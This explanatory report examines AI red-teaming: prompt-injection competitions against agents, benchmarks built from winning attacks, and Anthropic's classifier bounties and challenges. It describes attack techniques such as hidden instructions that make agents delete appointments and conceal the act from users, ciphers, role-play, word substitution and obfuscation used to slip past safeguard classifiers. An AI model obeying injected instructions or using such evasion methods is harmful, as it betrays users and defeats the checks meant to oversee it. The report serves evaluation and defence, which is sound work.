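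CAISI also found gaps in the benchmark's task list. It added tasks in which the agent downloads and runs an untrusted program, sends all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or writes personalised phishing emails to everyone the user is meeting. It frequently got the agent to do these things, which AgentDojo scores had not previously measured. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also spent several days fixing bugs in the original scenarios and extending the software. It published the result as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which connects AgentDojo to Inspect, a software framework for running AI tests.

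### The public competition of 2025

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a far larger test on its website, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), entrants attacked 22 models, some not yet public, from eight companies. The website hid the models' names.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a goal for the attacker and a definition of success. In one, a medical clerk agent must not reveal another patient's records. In another, a sales agent must not sell insulin above the legal price. The entrant plays the user in both, so the attacks are jailbreaks, although the organisers call them direct prompt injections. Other scenarios involve prompt injection in the sense used here. For example, the entrant writes a listing for a local event that must make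 a calendar assistant delete all of its user's appointments.

The competition offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded. The organisers also give a success rate of 12.7 per cent, probably because they divided by user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts. By that measure, the success rate was 5.7 per cent for direct attacks and 27.1 per cent for attacks hidden in outside material.

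Every model failed in every scenario, so the rate counted by task was 100 per cent. The 1.8 million attempts, if spread evenly, would come to nearly 1,900 for each pairing of a model with a scenario, which makes this result less surprising.

AI judges and simple programs made the first decision on each entry. Entrants could appeal to a stronger AI model, and then to staff at the UK institute. The developers helped pay for the competition but did not decide what counted as a win.

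Some entrants found weaknesses in the success criteria instead of in the agents. One scenario forbade the agent to speak French, and an entrant passed by having it repeat 100 times the word "week-end", which is French but looks English. Another entrant told the insulin seller that the product was ten times stronger than usual, which made the illegal price seem fair. This counted as a success even though the rules required the agent to break the law knowingly. The organisers found these cases by reading a sample of the winning entries and don't say how common they were, so the 62,000 successes include an unknown number of false ones.

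### The successor competition

Gray Swan then held a competition devoted to prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The competition used a stricter definition of success. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. For example, an agent might mark an email about an important deadline as read and then leave it out of its summary of urgent messages.

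| | 2025 competition | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks allowed | By the user or in outside material | In outside material only |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the main results |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus and more than 12,000 on Gemini, so a lack of effort does not explain Opus's better result.

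The entrants had some advantages over a real attacker because they saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But each attack had only one turn to work. Gray Swan also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround some of these models, so the rates describe the models themselves and are weak evidence about finished products.

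Companies whose models were under attack helped shape the competition's tasks. Anthropic proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design, and Meta helped develop the scenarios. The two government institutes commented on the scenarios and the scoring. Attacks on Anthropic's models had some of the lowest success rates. Nothing in the published results suggests that its advice biased the test, and its models had also done best in 2025. But of the people involved, only the attackers were clearly independent of the developers.

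### How far the winning attacks spread

In both competitions, the organisers tested attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that had worked on a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, including 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Those 44 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model in the competition. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5.

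In the 2025 results, models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were. Attacks that a developer's own testers collected against last year's model may well expose problems in this year's. This also means that a weakness can persist through several releases if nobody on the team thinks of the right attack.

An attack that worked once did not always work again, even on the same model. Dziemian and colleagues could try each competition entry only once per model, and they warn that a single try can be unreliable. They also note that an entrant who beat one model could rework the attack for the next, which makes attacks look more transferable than if they had been written separately.

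Reuse also makes the totals hard to interpret. To find near-copies, the organisers converted each winning text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked texts whose numbers were very similar. In the successor competition, the largest group had 63 texts, all written by one person. They used almost the same wording to tell a story about a simulated environment with a control panel, and together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

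The next three groups also came from one person each, and the fifth came from nine people. The copying that the organisers could see was thus mostly people copying their own work. Neither study traced who had seen whose work, so it is harder to tell how much entrants copied one another. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived at similar texts because they already knew the same techniques.

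Most winning attacks in 2025 were tailored to one scenario and one model, but there were also general templates. One template, which only needed the harmful request filled in, worked in 58 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. Prizes for the number of successes gave entrants a reason to reuse such a template as widely as possible.

The organisers of the second competition removed duplicates only if the texts were identical character for character and aimed at the same model and scenario, so an attack resubmitted with one comma changed would have counted twice. The 8,648 successes therefore overstate the number of weaknesses, and the number of separate ideas behind them is probably much smaller. The same problem can arise outside competitions. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger set of attacks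 may contain the same one repeated, and reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack.

### From competition entries to benchmark scores

After the 2025 competition, Gray Swan and the UK institute built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, or ART, from the winning entries. They applied a stricter AI judge and kept up to five attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. When they ran these on 19 models, one attempt per scenario broke 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. The 19 included models that had not been in the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

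Just over a year later, the benchmark had become too easy for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 gives ART results for Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Across 19 prompt-injection scenarios, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 4.8 per cent chance of success, compared with 6.1 per cent for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said its models had been at or near the best possible result for several releases, and that it had not yet found a good replacement that would be fair to all developers.

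The newer model, Mythos 5, looked slightly safer than Mythos Preview on the old public benchmark but much worse on a second test in the same document. That test used professional red teamers' attacks on agents that use a web browser, and Anthropic had updated the collection with stronger attacks as its models improved. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 obeyed the attacker in 29.7 per cent of attempts and in 71 of 129 environments, compared with 5.9 per cent of attempts and 19 environments for Mythos Preview.

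Web browsing differs from the tasks in ART, so the age of the attacks may not explain all of this. But a reader who saw only the ART score would have missed the problem. In response, Anthropic updated its safeguards, and then reported no successful attacks on Mythos 5 in any of the 129 environments. Those environments had revealed the problem, so finding no successful attacks there is weaker evidence than finding none among attacks Anthropic had not yet seen.

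By September 2026 Anthropic had replaced ART with a benchmark from Gray Swan's newer competitions. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked on many models. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 per cent chance of success against that model and a 6.5 per cent chance against Fable 5. The chance was 9.2 per cent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most others.

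The newer attacks seem harder to resist. With 15 attempts, they did slightly better against Fable 5 than ART's attacks did with 100 attempts against Mythos 5, a very similar model. The two tests used different scenarios and safeguards, so the comparison is only rough.

Anthropic leaves out of these results any model that people attacked in the competitions that supplied the benchmark. This is fair, because entrants tailored their attacks to those models, which therefore do worse than models that nobody targeted. But it also means that every score in the comparison comes from attacks developed against other models. Dziemian and colleagues had found that such attacks rarely work on a more resistant model. Gray Swan reduces this problem by choosing widely successful attacks, but readers still can't infer from a low score what the same people would have found if they had spent three weeks attacking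 Fable 5.1 itself.

### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against new models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In 2026 the company built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The Fable 5.1 system card gives results for both versions. The figures below are for models that reason before answering, without the additional filters that check incoming material for injections.

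| Model | Older attacker: attempts | Older attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

The figures for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier hands suspicious requests to it. In the stronger test, all the successful attacks were on answers from Opus 4.8, and none worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier, a safeguard against misuse by users, thus exposed them to attacks by third parties by passing their requests to a model that was easier to hijack.

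The comparison is cleaner for Sonnet 5, which handed over no requests in the older test. Its failure rate rose from 0.3 per cent of attempts in that test to 19.5 per cent in the new one. Gray Swan wrote both attackers and the 40 scenarios were the same, so a change of author cannot explain the rise, which must come mostly from the attacker's extra training. Anthropic considers that the new test favours the attacker much more than real conditions would, because Shade practises on the same scenarios in which it is then tested.

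The filters helped, but less than they appeared to in tests with the older attacker. With the filters on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.8 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.1 per cent for the older attacker.

### How outsiders' attacks become known attacks

When a competition ends, Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, to help make future models more robust. The UK and US government institutes receive the full set. The US institute, CAISI, says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements.

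A developer can therefore train its next model on the attacks that beat the last one. If it then reports a score on a benchmark from the same competition, the test and the defence share attack data, even though nobody at the company wrote the attacks. Leaving the models that entrants attacked out of the benchmark does not prevent this, because their successors may have learned from those attacks. Anthropic doesn't say in its system cards whether it trained its models on the competition entries it received. Training on them would be sensible and would protect users against those attacks, but it would make the benchmark a worse guide to how well the models resist new ones.

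Keeping attacks secret is one way to slow this down. For the successor competition, Gray Swan published the test software but only 95 attacks, all of them on Qwen and none of which had worked on a closed model. Other researchers can ask the company to run the full benchmark for them. Gray Swan says on its public results page, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that it keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Secrecy helps prevent accidental copying from the web, but it does not help with attacks that the developers have already received, and it makes the results harder for anyone else to check.

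Developers can also hold some attacks back from training and use them only for testing, much as CAISI held back some of its user tasks. This shows whether a defence has learned anything beyond the exact texts it saw. But a random split would not be enough for competition entries. If a developer put half of the 63 near-identical texts into training and half into the test, the model would be tested on attacks almost the same as those it was trained on. It would be safer to put all attacks from the same template, or the same author, on one side of the split.

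Refreshing the set addresses the problem more directly, because nobody can train on attacks that do not exist yet. Gray Swan had planned quarterly updates with new scenarios and the latest models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held the competition in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August. For the Fable 5.1 results, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to those in its previous report.

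Each refresh makes it harder to track progress over time, which is one reason Anthropic kept reporting ART scores after they had stopped being informative. New attacks also become outdated. A model released just after a competition faces attacks aimed at its predecessors and rivals until people can attack it directly.

Gray Swan now supplies the competitions, the benchmarks made from them and the automated attacker in Anthropic's tests. If its scenarios leave out a kind of attack, all three could miss it, just as AgentDojo's users missed the tasks that CAISI later added. Having independent teams write their own scenarios would reduce that risk more than running another competition round on the same website.

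The competitions have grown. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for the version that opened in October 2026. Reflection and other leading developers are also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty on prompt injection, and Reflection has entered its own model, Beam. The targets include the software that connects each model to its tools in real products, so the results should show more about what users face than those of the earlier competition, which ran with the filters off. However, the companies under attack are again helping to pay for the test.

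## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: an invited bounty, then a public challenge

Gray Swan ran its second competition on models without their usual filters, whereas Anthropic has invited people to attack its filters directly. Its Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an invited bounty, attackers worked on a prototype for two months and found no universal jailbreak. A revised version then did well in Anthropic's own automated test. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the system, and within a week a team of two had found a universal jailbreak. But the classifier, the grading, the rewards and the feedback had all changed since the bounty, so the larger number of attackers may not explain the different result.

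### How the classifiers are built

The name comes from a "constitution", a plain-English list of the content that the filters should allow or block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post announcing the method, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* how they turned the list into training data. A language model without safety training wrote questions for each category, and then answers to them. The team made more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Without the examples of allowed content, the filters stopped far fewer attacks, probably because a filter that can't recognise harmless chemistry has to be more lenient to avoid blocking ordinary users.

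Two filters guard the model. The input filter checks the user's message. The output filter scores the answer as the model writes it, and cuts it off if the score gets too high. Because the output filter checks only the answer, a user could try to evade it by first setting up a code for the model to answer in. The team therefore trained the input filter to block such attempts.

Anthropic's staff listed what was forbidden, and that list shaped both the training examples and the questions in the automated test. Two of them also built a library of text transformations that supplied variations for training and attacks for testing. Language models wrote the training examples and graded the test answers.

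### The invited bounty

Anthropic announced its search for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus scored most of the applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and the company invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and had at least three blocked by the filters. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

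Participants knew how the system was arranged and had to extract answers to ten questions. A language model compared each answer with a list of details that an unguarded model typically gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none had more than five. The filters were also far too strict for a real product, refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

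Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grader more than in the filters. Some participants reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless. Others got very long answers that happened to include many of the expected details. In these cases the success criterion probably made the safeguard look weaker than it was.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software fault that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker could still exploit the fault. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), its case for the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, accepts such faults as legitimate vulnerabilities.

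### The automated test of the revised version

The team then trained smaller, cheaper filters, this time only for chemical weapons, and greatly expanded the list of allowed content. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the new filters raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. They were less reliable on specialist material, wrongly blocking 26 per cent of a set of very hard chemistry questions.

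To test robustness, Anthropic generated 10,000 attack prompts, many based on known techniques. The prompts succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 per cent of the time with the filters on. No single prompt transformation got Claude to answer all ten test questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the filters also protected against universal jailbreaks.

To separate training from testing, the team set aside 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the training data, including some it had designed to get past classifiers. But the output filter did better on these attacks than on the others. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attacks were new only to the input filter, and that many confused Claude so badly that its answers looked suspicious.

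Anthropic also used its attack dataset to decide how strict the filters should be, choosing the setting that caught the most attacks within a limit on false alarms. The 4.4 per cent figure may therefore slightly overstate how well the filters work. A larger problem is that the attack set was static.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's website. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports 339 participants, over 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work, but these figures cover only people who passed the first question. In total, 13,960 people tried the challenge and spent more than 10,000 hours on it.

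For five days nobody passed all eight levels. On the last two days four entrants did, including the team of two, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. It judged only the team's jailbreak to be universal. Another was borderline, because its author had to feed the model parts of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two entrants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods were not general enough to count as universal.

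The most successful techniques were ciphers and other encodings, role-play, and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Anthropic also lists prompt injection, although the attacker here was the model's own user.

Sharma and colleagues had foreseen most of this. In the instructions they published for their input filter, they had already warned about ciphers, role-play and word substitution. The entrants succeeded by finding working versions of known kinds of attack. According to Anthropic's May 2025 report, this took each of the four at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

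### What changed between the bounty and the challenge

| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active, chosen from applicants | 13,960, of whom 339 passed a question |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Classifier | Prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic | A different version, for chemical weapons only |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
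| Feedback | Results after a report, then usually one retry | Automatic grading, with repeated tries |
| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report | None at first, then prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 from the third day |
| Best result | No report answered every question | Four entrants did, one with a universal jailbreak |

The change of classifier could easily explain the different results. A filter that refuses nearly half of ordinary requests will stop many attacks just by refusing so much. Anthropic has not published a refusal rate for the challenge version, but its revised filters refused much less than the prototype did.

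Feedback also helped the public entrants, who could have an answer graded, adjust the attack and try again. Those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of grading. Real attackers would have no such grader and would have to test an answer by following its instructions, which is much slower and harder.

However, Anthropic's figures show a higher pass mark than in the bounty on seven of the eight questions. It ranged from 42 to 91 per cent of the unguarded model's average score, compared with 50 per cent in the bounty. The automatic grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic found that rerunning it properly would have changed only 0.26 per cent of results.

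Luck may have played a part too. If the two systems were equally hard to break and people found universal jailbreaks at random, at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in the bounty's 4,720 hours would be e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28 per cent. Luck is a less likely explanation when we count all four entrants who answered every question. At a rate of four per 3,700 hours, the chance of none in the bounty would be below 1 per cent. Something other than luck probably made the challenge easier, but the results can't separate the effects of the classifier, the feedback and the crowd.

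The challenge undermines the builders' conclusion from their automated test. They had found no single technique that got the model to answer every question, but a determined team found one within a week. We can't calculate from this how much the automated test overstated the safeguard's strength, because the 4.4 per cent is the success rate for a fixed list of attempts, while the challenge showed that at least one universal jailbreak existed.

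### How the bounties entered the safety argument

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Anthropic applied the protections as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 was that capable. It assumed that these people would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and therefore a universal jailbreak.

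In the argument that followed, Anthropic cited its bounty results as evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, and the continuing bounty as a way to hear about new ones. The company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to exist on at most one day in every five to ten, because it would usually learn of them quickly and retrain the classifiers.

The argument depends on people who find jailbreaks reporting them. Anthropic offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000, and calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. If criminals paid more, skilled people might sell to them instead. The company said it would watch for such markets and could raise its rewards.

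The classifiers in the released product were also smaller than those that people had attacked, and Anthropic had set them to refuse fewer harmless requests. The company acknowledged that they might be less robust. In a replay of successful attacks from an early bounty, the release version blocked 98.3 per cent and an earlier system blocked 93.1 per cent. This is weak evidence of progress, because replaying old attacks doesn't test the classifiers against people who adapt to them.

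By then the bounty and other red teaming had found several working jailbreaks. Most produced answers much worse than an unguarded model's, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes. It also tested whether one expert's jailbreak would help a novice. Twenty-four people without biology experience, in three groups of eight, wrote plans for acquiring a virus. The group with the jailbroken model did no better than the group with only internet search, while the group with an unguarded model did better than both. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the model's answers less.

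Anthropic also used attacks from outsiders as training data. It took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming and divided them by date. It generated variations on the first half and trained a classifier on them, which cut the success rate of prompts in the second half from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Dividing by date imitates real use, where a company learns from past attacks and faces later ones. But, as with a random split of competition entries, one person's attacks could appear in both halves.

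### The weakness behind the 2026 redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two related weaknesses that further testing exposed. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a dangerous request through harmless material, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving dangerous chemicals innocent names. The answer then looks harmless to the output filter, because the key to decoding it is in the user's message.

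The original team knew about the danger, since it relied on the input filter to catch such codes. But it wrongly assumed that two filters working separately would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether outsiders or Anthropic's staff first found each weakness, though public entrants had already used word substitution successfully in February 2025.

These attacks also make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 per cent, and another cut it to 32 per cent. The difference between the two worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

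The new design replaces the separate filters with one that reads the answer together with the request. This made the code words easier to recognise but increased the computation needed for filtering by half. Anthropic then added a first stage that needs much less computation. It checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the more demanding filter. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal states that Claude produces anyway as it writes. That version refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic in a month-long trial.

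Red teamers attacked each version with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues recorded a high-risk flaw if an attack got the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Flaws that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
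| One filter for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, replaced half the questions, and gave participants the old questions with their marking guides. The lower pay for partial jailbreaks could by itself have reduced the number of flaws participants reported.

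The third row needs a larger correction. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak in the two-stage system, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers outside the bounty found one in the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty alone would have suggested that the system had no such weakness. The bounty participants had not built the system, so the gap more likely comes from differences in skill, tools and effort.

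Anthropic's publicity also reports fewer successful attacks than its research does. The web post about the redesign, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak of the first generation, while the accompanying paper lists four attacks that got answers to every question against Anthropic's later version of the first-generation design.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit, or tune a safeguard to a limited set of test cases, and say that regular human red teaming remains essential. They also separated the attackers used for training and testing more strictly, testing the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training.

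### Bounty terms and their critics

Anthropic has raised the top reward for these bounties from $15,000 in 2024 to $35,000, but has kept most of them closed to the public. The bounty described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) ended on 18 May after about a week. Participants had to apply for an invitation, and then moved to a new invitation-only bounty on Claude Opus 4.

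*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that applicants to Anthropic's current program need relevant experience and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The post argues that AI companies' bounties are generally too narrow. It proposes looser entry requirements, more public submissions, higher rewards for the worst flaws, and published examples of accepted and rejected reports, and suggests that AI graders could handle the extra work.

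Anthropic has not replied on the forum. It said it required invitations in May 2025 so that it could give participants timely feedback. But its February challenge was open to anyone and used automatic grading for nearly 14,000 people, so a public programme is possible, at least for a week. According to the forum post, the May announcement also included a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks but did not explicitly offer payment.

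Non-disclosure agreements can stop a working attack from spreading, but they may also prevent participants from publicly disputing how the company classified their reports. Anthropic published how many of the 113 reports in its first bounty it excluded, and why, but outsiders can't check those decisions without seeing the reports.

Critics also disagree with Anthropic about what deserves a reward. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the first bounty set a single universal jailbreak as its goal, because an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. According to the forum post, even one successful attempt could be enough to help a terrorist group.

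The disagreement is about how much help an attacker needs. A jailbreak that works on two questions is a minor problem if a novice needs dozens of reliable answers, but it could be a serious one if a trained chemist is missing one step. Anthropic says its ASL-3 measures do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks, and it acknowledges in its safeguards report that protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

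## Claude Fable 5: many groups of attackers, one set of cyber safeguards

Anthropic has since built classifiers of the same kind to stop hacking. By the time it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, eight groups had attacked the model's cyber safeguards or a close copy of them. Participants in one bounty made 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded, while government testers had a working jailbreak within a few hours. Researchers at Amazon then found another way past the safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. The groups' results are hard to compare because they differed in access, effort and skill, and several attacked a different model.

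### What the safeguards should block

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners, mainly organisations that defend important software, partly because of its skill at hacking. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and far better than the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, each model received known crashes in part of the Firefox browser and had to write a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make software do something it should not. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of trials, Mythos Preview in 70.8 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent.

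The classifiers use the two-stage design that Anthropic had developed for its weapons filters, with a probe as the first stage. The company weighted the training examples towards long tasks in which Claude works as an agent, because it considers those the main route to widespread abuse. On most of its products, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

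This handover limits what the safeguards can achieve, because an attacker they block can still use Opus 4.8. With that model's default safeguards in place, Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57 per cent of the company's test tasks. Fable 5's stronger safeguards keep hackers from using the new model's extra skill, but they do little to stop simple attacks that an older model can already carry out.

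After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should and should not block. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, because these help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or breaking into a network. Security professionals do this work every day with permission, but Anthropic doesn't yet have a good enough way to limit access to those professionals.

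Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but the classifiers block a large share of them as a safety margin. Benign work such as debugging should get through, although the margin blocks some of it too. Where these boundaries lie became important in June, because Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious it was to get past the outermost one.

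### Eight groups of testers

Anthropic wrote the tasks for most of the tests. These tasks include exploiting vulnerabilities, developing ransomware and worms, and taking over a target system. Some need only a few actions from the model, while others need a long interaction. A dash in the table means Anthropic does not give the detail.

| Attackers | Target | Access | Effort | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
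| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Direct, with rewinds and up to 400 turns | – | Anthropic's | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Website only, no rewinds | About 100,000 attempts in some 1,000 hours | Anthropic's | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | Website only, no rewinds | 2,000 submissions | Anthropic's | No jailbreak |
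| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Custom attack software | About ten days, plus earlier work | Anthropic's | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Probably the same version of Opus 4.8 | – | About 20 hours | Anthropic's | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | – | – | Anthropic's | Completed none of the tasks |
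| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | – | 30 public jailbreaks | Its own | No harmful single requests answered |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | – | A few hours, then about two more days | Its own | A jailbreak for single requests, and partial success with agents |

Bounty participants worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on Gray Swan's website. They could write the model's standing instructions and use other AI models, provided the model under test did all the key intellectual work. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks that defenders also perform, and relied on rewording or extra software built for the task.

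The bounty's 100,000 attempts in about 1,000 hours average one every 36 seconds. Most attempts must have been quick, or several must have run at once, so the total is a poor measure of the serious effort the safeguards withstood. Far fewer attempts targeted Fable 5 itself, partly because Anthropic vetted the participants in the private bounty and ran it only briefly.

Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind after a block and break the task into smaller pieces, as a real attacker could. According to SC Media, its success rates were 5.4 per cent against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the tasks "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage".

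Because of that simplicity, Anthropic does not regard the remaining 5 per cent as a significant weakness. The simplicity is a fair reason to worry less about the successes, but it also makes the failures weaker evidence about long and complicated operations.

Longer operations may be easier to catch, however. In a test of exploit writing, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, though nobody was trying to evade them. 10a Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. An attacker might therefore do better by keeping the pieces small and separate, which Trajectory Labs, another hired firm, later tried on Fable 5.1.

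### How much the stand-in model matters

Anthropic said in SC Media that it had so far seen no successful jailbreaks for complex tasks "on our production system". But Trajectory Labs had found a way to make Opus 4.8, behind Fable 5's safeguards, exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The firm had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

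The two statements are compatible if Anthropic excludes the Firefox exploit because the target was Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. But the public bounty also ran on Opus 4.8. If that system is similar enough to Fable 5 for the bounty's result to count in favour of the safeguards, the Firefox exploit should count against them.

The choice of model can also hide a weakness in the safeguards. Opus 4.8 rarely wrote working Firefox exploits even without safeguards, so a tester who got past the classifiers could still fail because the model wasn't capable enough. Fable 5 might have completed the same task. Anthropic mostly avoided this problem by choosing tasks that older models could usually complete, but the problem remains for the hardest tasks.

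A probe trained on one model's internal states may work better or worse on another's. The bounty used the same classifier as Fable 5, but Anthropic trained the bounty's probe separately for Opus 4.8, using the same data. Running the same successful attacks on both systems would show how much this difference matters, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

### Why the testers' results differ

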